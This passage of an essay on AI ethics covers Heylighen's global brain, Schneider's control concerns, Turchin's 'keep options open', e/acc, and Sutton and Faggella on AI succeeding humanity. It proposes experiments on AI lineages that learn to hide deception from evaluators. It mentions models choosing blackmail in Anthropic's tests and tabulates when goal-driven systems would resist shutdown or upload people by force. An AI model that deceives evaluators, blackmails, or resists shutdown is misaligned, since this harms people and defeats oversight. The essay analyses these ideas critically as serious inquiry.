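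An experiment could test whether breeders can keep deception under control. Researchers would start several lineages from the same small model and let each generation help design the next. Depending on the lineage, either human ratings or automatic tests would determine which systems got more computing power. After a few dozen generations, the researchers would give every lineage tasks whose correct answers only they knew, and count the false reports. If Harris's model is right, deception aimed at human evaluators should be more common in the lineages that people rated.

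In another group, the evaluators would remove every system they caught deceiving them. If false reports then became rare on the secret tasks as well, Boudry and Friederich's confidence in designers would look justified. If the evaluators caught fewer systems while false reports on the secret tasks became more common, they would have been selecting for systems that hide their deception better.

The hopeful argument needs a different test. Researchers could let an AI agent deal repeatedly with a weaker partner and vary how much the agent would keep if the partner retaliated. An agent that cooperates when it would keep 1 point a round after retaliation, but defects when it would keep 3, cooperates only because of the threat. An agent that cooperates in both cases must have some other reason, such as concern for its partner or a suspicion that someone is testing it. To tell these reasons apart,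 researchers would have to find out how the agent, when it believes nobody is watching, treats partners who cannot retaliate.

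## Would a superhuman intelligence include people?

The repeated game treats humanity and a superintelligence as two separate players. Heylighen expects them to be parts of one system, which he calls the global brain. *The Global Brain FAQ*, on the project's website, traces the term to the writer Peter Russell in 1983. *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) uses it for the network of everyone on the planet and their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Heylighen thinks this network will solve problems far too hard for any of its members, with no person, organisation or computer in charge. He does not expect it to turn against people, because its intelligence would come from what they do.

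This hope depends on two independent claims: that superhuman intelligence has to arise in a network that includes people, and that being included will protect them.

Heylighen uses public transport to show how such a network might take its aims from people. Travellers' software reports where they want to go and what they are willing to pay, and the system sends vans and buses to suit them. A government can add charges for harm to others. For example, a bus ticket might cost €5 and a train ticket €6, while the bus journey causes €3 worth of pollution and the train journey €1. Adding these charges makes the train cheaper, at €7 against €8 for the bus. The recommendation then depends on both what travellers want and what officials charge.

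### A brain in a vat

In 2010 David Chalmers analysed the argument that machines slightly better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, and so on until machines far surpassed us. Heylighen replied in 2012, in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, that intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with the world through senses and action, so a program closed off from it could not become superhuman by improving itself. He argued that only a network of people, computers and other technologies could become superhuman.

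*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that a program that rewrites its own code may run more efficiently but learns nothing new about the world by doing so. Today's language models have already absorbed most of the knowledge that people gathered over millennia of observation and experiment, so someone has to collect new data before the models can learn much more. In Heylighen's example, no system, however intelligent, can predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable data on people's changing feelings and circumstances.

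He also argues that no machine could calculate the best action in a complicated world. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a program that examined every possible game would have to consider

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A machine that tried to remove every possible obstacle to its plans would therefore never finish. But chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without examining every game. A machine can be superhuman if it chooses better than people do, and it can be dangerous after removing only the obstacles that matter.

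### What machines can do without bodies

By late 2026, systems trained mainly on text and code had achieved a lot without bodies. In May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Heylighen accepts that AI has produced impressive mathematics, but he regards mathematics as a closed world in which extra computing power helps a lot. He cites early evidence that AI agents do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions.

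Ordinary paid work is more open-ended than mathematics. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Freelance projects are much more clearly defined than running a hospital, and the agent still failed on most of them. Even so, the 2012 claim now looks wrong if it means that a system needs rich senses and a body of its own to do a wide range of difficult work.

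Heylighen can reply that these systems were never really isolated. People wrote the text they learned from, set their tasks, and run the power stations and chip factories. This is true, but it protects people less than it seems to. People cannot take back text that a model has already learned from. They could stop setting tasks, but an agent with one long task can divide it into thousands of smaller ones without their help. Their control over electricity and chips is a better safeguard, as long as machines can't produce their own.

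A superhuman intelligence could also need contact with the world without needing people. Heylighen lists sensors, robots, satellites, microscopes and telescopes among the things that will supply new knowledge, and a machine might learn to operate all of them. He thinks people working together are best at deciding what to look for, because they have their own intuitions, experience and values. That may be true now, but it could change as machines improve.

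*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a commentary on a paper about a benevolent global brain, grants that the scenario is plausible but finds no strong argument that it is likely. Individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain develops.

### Goals that form along the way

Two of Heylighen's colleagues at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels questioned whether an intelligent system has to start with goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it assumes an agent that is already separate from its surroundings and knows what it wants. They are interested in how such agents and goals come to exist, a process they call open-ended intelligence.

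Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of an argument between two people who have to act together. The two start with no common goal. As they talk, each changes what the other thinks, and they may reach an agreement that neither could have predicted, or they may fight. Weinbaum and Veitas consider evolution the most significant case because it produces organisms that solve problems nobody had formulated. If a global brain developed in this way, people would help form its goals by taking part.

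The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used this idea to criticise Bostrom. Goertzel (2015) argues in *Superintelligence* that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky picture an intelligent system as a maximiser of some reward, then treat the dangers of that design as dangers of AI in general. He adds that they show catastrophe is possible but often discuss it as if they had shown it is likely. He thinks that if intelligence is open-ended, the danger looks smaller and the future is as uncertain as it has always been.

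Goertzel is right that an argument about reward-maximisers does not automatically apply to other machines. But if we are uncertain about a system's goals, we also have less reason to expect them to be friendly. The argument between two people can end in violence, and if one is much stronger, the agreement may mostly reflect what that person wanted. An open-ended system can also have a drive to survive. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a design for general AI, adopts Weinbaum's view that pursuing a reward is not what makes a system intelligent. In its summary, an intelligent system maintains its existence within a boundary while trying to become something more.

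Heylighen has since described another way for a machine to acquire people's values. Language models learn from human writing, and most writers condemn murder. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing. He concludes that these models learn knowledge and values together, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. In his view, Bostrom's claim that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal therefore does not apply to language models.

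Heylighen is probably right about the paperclips. But the models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's experiments had also learned from human writing. Heylighen mentions that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this by training models to refuse, but if that training is needed, learning from people is not enough to prevent blackmail.

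### The road to Eden

Heylighen's most hopeful account of the global brain is *Return to Eden?* (2013). He predicts that within a few decades it will have practical versions of four divine attributes: it will have all the knowledge needed to solve people's problems, be available anywhere at any time, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. HuffPost (2014), in an admiring summary, calls the last the hardest to justify. The case for it relies partly on the decline in human violence, as John Smart's did, but a network that connects peaceful people may still treat some of them badly.

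Heylighen admits four main dangers on the way. In a closely connected world, one failure can set off others. Suppose each failure causes R more on average. One fault then leads to

1/(1 − R)

failures in total, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the failures may spread through the whole network. So connections that let help arrive faster can also make a breakdown much worse.

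Another danger is what he calls psychological parasites, which make people lose touch with reality. His 2026 paper describes something similar in chatbots that flatter their users and confirm their delusions, after which some users have become psychotic or killed themselves. He also fears that people will lose abilities by living passively, and that those who find the changes too fast will turn against them. He proposes precautions, including a "global immune system". All these risks are serious, but he presents them as side effects of technology. His four dangers do not include a global brain that works well but pursues aims its members do not share.

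### Firms, states and markets

People already belong to large systems that process information and make decisions. Tobacco companies, for example, consisted entirely of people, many of whom smoked. For decades the companies publicly disputed the evidence that smoking causes cancer, even after some of their own scientists had accepted it. Probably few employees wanted customers to die. But each did a small part of the work, and the company could replace a manager who refused.

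A state can likewise act against its own citizens. The Soviet Union needed physicists and programmers like Turchin, but it did not need him in particular, and it expelled him. Heylighen argues that a global brain would require diverse and independent members, because if everyone made the same choices it would be no smarter than one person. This is a good reason to expect variety among its members, but it protects an individual only if nobody else can contribute the same thing.

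Markets can produce results that hardly anyone intends. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants went on exporting grain and cattle while about a million people died of hunger and disease. The starving were part of the market, but they had no money, so their need had almost no effect on where the food went. In Heylighen's transport system, a van might similarly pass by a poor patient who needs to get to hospital and collect six commuters who together will pay more. Heylighen does not want market forces to "reign supreme", and a government could subsidise the patient's journey, but the patient would then be relying on the government to do so.

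Heylighen says that people would keep control because the global brain would cease to exist if they all stopped using it. But they would have to stop together, and each person could have a reason to stay even if everyone would prefer the network to end. Suppose, for example, that each person would gain 20 points if everyone left but lose 100 points by leaving alone.

Membership can protect people when it comes with power. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, where voters can remove a government that lets them starve. A global brain might also protect its members if they could vote on its aims, see what it was doing and leave without being ruined. Someone would have to establish and defend those rights, because connecting people to the brain would not by itself create them.

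### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, agrees with Heylighen that people are becoming parts of a global brain, but thinks it could harm them. She argues that at least one AI system that surpasses people in some or all respects will combine with search engines, apps and sensors into an adaptive global network. People who exchange information with it, as they already do with social media, will then be part of a global brain. She thinks such a network may already exist and, if not, will probably exist within five to ten years.

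She calls the network "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it has developed goals of its own. A leashed network could let a government watch everyone and a company manipulate them. Schneider describes how social media companies keep users on their platforms by showing them emotional material, which reinforces what they already believe. Users are fully included, since they supply the data and receive the feedback, but the company runs the exchange for profit.

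Schneider says that earlier writers on the global brain did not anticipate problems such as social media bubbles. This is a little unfair to Heylighen, whose idea of psychological parasites comes close. The criticism is fairer when applied to his 2002 predictions that software would keep each user's profile strictly on the user's own computer, and that large corporations would lose power over people on the internet. Schneider reports that Google now handles about 92 per cent of searches.

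An autonomous network raises what Schneider calls the megasystem control problem. Companies test and correct their own products, but nobody is responsible for what the products do together. In 2011, for example, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round, until it passed $23 million. Nobody had to buy the book, and a person eventually noticed. Schneider fears that far more capable systems will interact in ways that people can neither notice nor correct, because they can't tell where one network ends and another begins. Her evidence for this is thinner than her evidence about social media, since it comes mainly from single chatbots and a simulated game of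 hide-and-seek.

A network that starts with people may come to need them less. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that the parts of a living body are not logically necessary to it, since surgeons can replace a joint or a kidney with an artificial one. Suppose people make 80 per cent of a network's decisions, and each year machines take over a tenth of those that people still make. After twenty years, people would make about 10 per cent. They might all still be connected to the network, but it could probably carry on if they disconnected.

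## Which goals the value system would give a superhuman system

A network or machine that could carry on without people would act on whatever goals it had. Designers who took those goals from the project's ethics would have at least five to choose from:

1. Maximise its own fitness. This is Heylighen's meaning of life, applied to a machine.
2. Secure humanity's survival. In the Manifesto on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn ask everyone to preserve the species.
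3. Keep evolution going. The page of short answers on Principia Cybernetica suggests calling evil anything that "destroys, kills or thwarts the development of fit systems".
4. Preserve individual minds. Turchin and Joslyn want integration to make the creative core of each person immortal.
5. Keep options open. Turchin gives this advice at the end of his 1977 book.

### Turchin's labyrinth

Turchin arrived at his advice by asking whether humanity might be in a blind alley. He thought ants were in one, because their brains are so small that nothing new arises when they join into a colony. People might also prove unsuitable for further integration, and other forms of life might have to take over. Since nobody can know this in advance, he recommended preserving as many variations as possible, "even in some miniature, compressed form", and not cutting off any possibility irreversibly. He compared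 evolution to a walk through a labyrinth, where someone who turns right at a junction should mark the place so as to be able to come back and go left. Historians do some of this marking, but he suspected that written records were not enough and that societies might have to try several solutions to each problem side by side.

A small calculation shows why Turchin's advice makes sense. Suppose a society could irreversibly merge all its members' minds, with a 60 per cent chance that the result would be worth 100 points and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −100. Merging now has an expected value of 20. If the society loses 10 points by waiting a century but learns which result it would get, it can merge only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. But the calculation requires a scale for comparing outcomes, which Turchin's advice does not include. For example,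 two laboratories still hold stocks of the smallpox virus. Destroying them would irreversibly end a variation, and someone has to judge whether keeping it is worth the risk.

Turchin also wanted guarantees that no level of control would ever become final, though he did not claim to know whether they were possible. He feared the perfectly stable, contented societies in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. He imagined humanity running forever like a gigantic clock, with births and deaths replacing the parts, and found this as sickening as immediate annihilation. Later generations might not mind, so he wondered whether people should make their wish for development permanent while they still had it. Doing so would itself close off a possibility, as a constitution does when it forbids abolishing elections.

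### Four cases

A system that looks after humanity usually has to keep itself running too, so several of these goals will often lead to the same action. They conflict in cases like the following:

- Replacement: people have an even chance of lasting another million years. Machines that took over their land and energy would have a 99 per cent chance, and would go on evolving.
- The unchanging society: the system can keep humanity safe and fairly content for as long as the Sun allows, provided that nobody ever changes anything.
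- Forced uploading: the system can scan every brain and run the result on a computer, but scanning destroys the brain. Half of the population has refused. To keep the case simple, assume that people would survive the transfer.
- Shutdown: the engineers responsible for the system order it to switch itself off.

A system that pursued one goal and nothing else would probably act as follows:

| Goal | Replacement | Unchanging society | Forced uploading | Shutdown |
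|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fitness | Go ahead if the machines are its copies | Refuse if it could spread faster otherwise | Go ahead if this helps it spread | Resist, unless obeying leads to more copies |
| Humanity's survival | Refuse | Accept | Upload enough people for a reserve population | Obey, unless people need it to survive |
| Continued evolution | Go ahead | Refuse | Go ahead if uploaded minds develop further | Obey if evolution will go on as well without it |
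| Individual minds | Go ahead only after storing everyone | Accept only if nobody dies | Upload everyone | Obey if no mind will be lost |
| Open options | Refuse, or keep some people in reserve | Refuse for humanity as a whole | Refuse, because nobody can undo it | Obey if people can switch it on again |

Replacing humanity with machines would put humanity's survival in direct conflict with continued evolution. Even a system that cared about humanity might replace people, depending on whom it counted as human. Turchin and Joslyn expected immortal people to become as different from us as we are from viruses, so the system might consider the machines humanity's descendants. It could also follow Turchin's advice to keep options open by preserving only a few thousand people on an island, or frozen embryos and a good library, and the advice would then give it no reason to spare the other eight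 billion people.

The unchanging society is assumed to be safe, so the editors could not object that it would perish because it had stopped developing. A system whose only goal was humanity's survival would therefore build the clocklike society that sickened Turchin. Someone could reject that society only if they valued development for its own sake.

### Permission and authority

Forced uploading is the clearest case in which the project's ethics lacks a value it needs. Turchin and Joslyn wanted integration to be voluntary, but mainly for the sake of creativity. A woman who has refused might have 40 years left to live and produce one unit of creative work a year. If the system uploaded her by force, resentment might halve her output, but she would go on working indefinitely. After 80 years she would have produced 40 units, as many as in her natural life, and every later year would be a gain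 for evolution. Concern for her creativity therefore gives the system a reason to limit her resentment, but no lasting reason to ask her permission.

A system that keeps options open would refuse to scan people against their will only because the scan destroys the brain. With a harmless scanner, it could copy them without their consent, since every copy adds a variation. A volunteer and someone taken in her sleep are equally fit if both last equally long. Consent therefore has to be added as a separate value, which the editors would probably have welcomed.

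The shutdown case needs a different addition, because none of the five goals gives any weight to the engineers' authority to turn the system off. With any of them, the system obeys or resists depending on what it expects to happen next, much as the agent in the replacement example accepted a better successor and refused a worse one. The goal of keeping options open comes closest to producing reliable obedience, because people can restart a system that is off but may be unable to stop one that is running. A machine that nobody can switch off is also a final level of control. But even a system with this goal might resist if it expected people to do something irreversible as soon as it was off.

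### An ethics for artificial agents

In *Ethics and Complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen argue that the standard ethical theories cannot guide such systems because they deal only with human conduct. They call for a "Copernican revolution" that would extend ethics to every agent that faces moral decisions, including AI agents, robots and organisations of all sizes. They point out that people had to invent new ways of regulating behaviour each time their groups grew much larger. The relevant group is now the whole planet, with some 8 billion people and many billions of devices.

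Vidal and Heylighen object to fixed rules because circumstances change. The religious ban on pork may once have protected people from disease, but hygiene has since made pork safe. They object to maximising a measure of benefit because this assumes that someone can define the measure clearly, that it will never change, and that the consequences of actions are predictable. A goal can become irrelevant while an agent is still pursuing it. This is a good argument against giving a superhuman system any of the five goals to maximise. They view virtue ethics more favourably, because a person can learn courage through feedback, by correcting for both cowardice and recklessness. But virtue ethics aims to make people good, and they hope to find virtues that an organisation or a machine could have too.

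Vidal and Heylighen are cautious even about evolutionary ethics because, as the project had already said, evolved solutions fit past situations. They still think people can learn from evolution, and they answer the charge of deriving "ought" from "is" by comparing it with the problem of induction. Nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, yet scientists have learned a great deal by assuming that it will. Vidal and Heylighen think people can likewise make progress in ethics without proof.

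The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who has generalised wrongly will eventually see a prediction fail. But if a system uploaded everyone by force and they all lived for a million years, no observation would show that its goal had been wrong. Vidal and Heylighen come close to this difficulty when they ask what it would mean to keep the moral rules that "work best", but they leave their own proposals to a later paper. Their advice would at least make a system treat its goals as provisional, which is safer than certainty in all four cases, but someone would still have to decide when the goals needed changing and who could change them.

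### Following "the will of the universe"

Some present-day writers, like the project, take evolution or the growth of intelligence as their standard, and they apply it directly to AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its two founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), rely on work by the physicist Jeremy England, which they take to show that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn it into disorder. They regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as instances of this tendency. They want people to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations, and they have no particular allegiance to biological life.

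Turchin also believed in a cosmic trend that people should join, feared social stagnation, and expected minds to leave biology and spread through space. Yet he and Joslyn thought conscious human effort had taken over from natural selection, and they predicted a world government. Jezos and bayeslord distrust central control because they think regulators understand complex societies too poorly to steer them, and they prefer to leave adaptation to competition.

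These similarities do not show that the movement took anything from the project. Prisco (2024), in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, identifies Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum-computing researcher. He compares the movement with Russian cosmism and with the extropians, technological optimists of the 1980s and 1990s, and names the philosopher Nick Land as an inspiration. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, holds that cybernetics helped such thinking move its focus from human beings to "Life itself". This makes a shared background plausible, but Thomas's claim is about cybernetics as a whole.

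To show that variety must be kept up, Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite Fisher's theorem on natural selection. In its simplest form, it gives the rise in average fitness per generation as

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness and Var(w) its variance. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies that stay the same size and half of companies that grow by 20 per cent a year. The average growth factor is 1.1, the variance is 0.01, and in one year the average rises by about 0.009. But the growing companies also crowd out the others. After 20 years they make up 97 per cent of the economy, and the variance has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Competition uses up variety unless new kinds of company keep appearing, so someone who wants to preserve as many variations as possible, as Turchin did, will sometimes have to protect the losers.

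The appeal to physics also gives no reason to hurry. Diamond tends to turn into graphite very slowly at room temperature and pressure, but nobody has a duty to speed it up. A reader who commented on the founders' notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Supporters could answer that they favour more intelligence rather than decay, but then they are choosing among the outcomes physics allows.

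Prisco, who supports the movement, wants a version of it "with a human face". He argues that people are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will. This correction is humane, but the will of the universe then no longer gives the guidance it was supposed to give, because it also includes the wish to slow AI down.

### Where evolution might go by itself

Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that nobody needs to worry about creating "zombies", or intelligent systems without consciousness, because conscious systems will have an evolutionary advantage. A reader commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identified this as a central point of disagreement. If the claim is false, a civilisation that follows evolution could end up with no conscious beings left to benefit.

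In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how that could happen. Uploaded minds first buy arithmetic from a specialised program instead of doing it themselves, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose out to the more efficient. The world may end up full of structures more intricate than anything alive today, but with no conscious beings. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, because jokes, dancing and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

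Bostrom argues that play might not survive as a form of display, like a peacock's tail, which shows that its owner can bear the burden of growing it. Advanced minds could use fewer resources by hiring auditors to certify their qualities, much as bankers already prefer a bank statement to an expensive watch as evidence of wealth.

Life's record of progress does not rule these outcomes out either. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the others and would look back on billions of years of success. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen. Jezos and bayeslord may be right about consciousness, but they infer their view from a general principle, and nobody knows what consciousness contributes to competition among machines.

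Both scenarios could satisfy a system whose goal was to keep evolution going, since organisation keeps growing in them. Bostrom rejects the idea that being fitter would make the winners deserve the world. He points out that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than they were, but the outcome would not be good.

Bostrom proposes changing which minds have an evolutionary advantage. A government could tax minds that outsource everything and subsidise those that enjoy their lives. It should not try to prevent every new kind of mind, because that could require a "fossilized" society, which he finds as undesirable as Turchin did. But a country that adopted such taxes on its own would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world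 government, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce.

A singleton looks like exactly what Turchin warned against, a level of control with nothing above it. Bostrom answers part of this worry by arguing that a singleton could interfere very little and permit experiments, since it could step in later if one went badly. But he admits that it might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Turchin's position has a similar difficulty, because whoever was strong enough to stop every level of control from becoming final would hold final control themselves. A singleton whose one unchangeable law kept its own powers open to revision might satisfy both men, if that law could last for a million years.

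### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, thinks AI systems or technologically enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity. He gave four reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation represents a single human view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

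The first of these reasons is the absence of a singleton, so Sutton's conclusion is inevitable only if people never form one or reach a looser agreement on this point. The last reason is plausible as a long-run tendency, though highly intelligent people, such as professors of mathematics, seldom rule countries. Even if all four are true, they show only what will happen, not whether it would be good. Sutton recognises this and says that succession could turn out well or badly. At an event reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he was less guarded and called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

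Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He says that, from the point of view of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now creating designed beings. People can copy intelligence by having children without understanding it, but he expects designers to understand what they make and so be able to improve it. That expectation has not yet been met, since engineers train large AI models without fully knowing how they work. Sutton adds that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

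Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to trust a successor. The Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to a new generation of them. When Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record is poor, Patel answered that someone who wanted change in Russia in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks.

Towards the end of the conversation, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. This requirement would rule out forced uploading and probably replacement. But it does not follow from the four stages of the universe, since the earlier transitions, such as the one from stars to planets, involved no consent. Sutton took the requirement from ordinary human morality, as Turchin and Joslyn did when they insisted on free integration.

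Sutton adds another such value when he discusses shutdown. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and suggests regarding some of them as citizens, though not self-driving cars. A state could imprison such a citizen after a trial, but its officials could not switch the system off to inspect it. If some machines do have interests of this kind, people owe them something, and that would depend on what the machines can experience rather than how long they are likely to last.

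### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants people to decide what sort of being should come after them. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" makes moral worth a result of the other qualities. Turchin and Joslyn's remarks about "human plankton" suggest something similar. Bostrom's plague is a counterexample to the claim that ability to survive brings moral worth, and a brilliant, durable machine that felt nothing would be a counterexample for capability and intelligence.

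Guests in Faggella's interview series have added conditions. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith would rather see a whole civilisation grow wiser with the help of AI. Carlsmith has also written about "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, which he partly shares. Someone with that mistrust would want to know what a successor cared about before admiring its abilities.

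A critic writing in *Alignment and succession* objects to maximising any single measure of value. Maximising complexity, on one standard definition, would produce random noise. Maximising entropy would produce a thin, even gas, and minimising it would produce a motionless universe at absolute zero. The critic compares believers in succession to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees that score higher on every quality its visitors can name. Faggella avoids the problem by coining his own word, "potentia", for what a successor should have more of.

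In the comments, a defender takes "potentia" to mean that life becomes more complex in a way that respects individuals. The respect for individuals makes this goal more attractive, but it does not follow from complexity. The critic's own remedy is that people may defend their part of the universe without having to prove that they deserve it. Another reader objects that machines could claim the same right. The critic could fairly reply that defending one's own part is different from seizing someone else's, but this distinction needs a rule about what belongs to whom.

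Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a "new humanism" to oppose these views. People who hold them may reasonably answer that preferring one's own species needs a defence too. A person's refusal to be replaced seems to matter for the simpler reason that her life is her own, and this reason would apply equally to a conscious machine.

### Preferences and written principles

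Designers could instead tell a system to do what people want. It would then leave alone the half of the population that had refused uploading, and would normally switch itself off when asked. But people disagree, so it would need some way to combine their wishes, and changing those wishes might be easier than fulfilling them. If it could make everyone want the unchanging society, it would satisfy their preferences perfectly. Turchin was already worried in 1977 about the manipulation of desires, and about what a detailed understanding of the brain would make possible.

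A written principle, such as "never upload anyone who has refused", is harder to get around in this way, but Vidal and Heylighen's objection that no author foresees every case applies to it. For example, a woman may refuse at thirty and change her mind at eighty, when a stroke has left her unable to say so. Patel suggests treating AI systems somewhat as parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning their lives for them.

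Neither people's preferences nor a list of principles guarantees that humanity will last. Voters, for example, may prefer cheap energy now to safety over the next century. Designers could therefore add survival as a constraint to either, so that the system looked for what people wanted only among plans that were safe enough. They would still have to specify what it should do if people understood the danger and chose an unsafe plan anyway.
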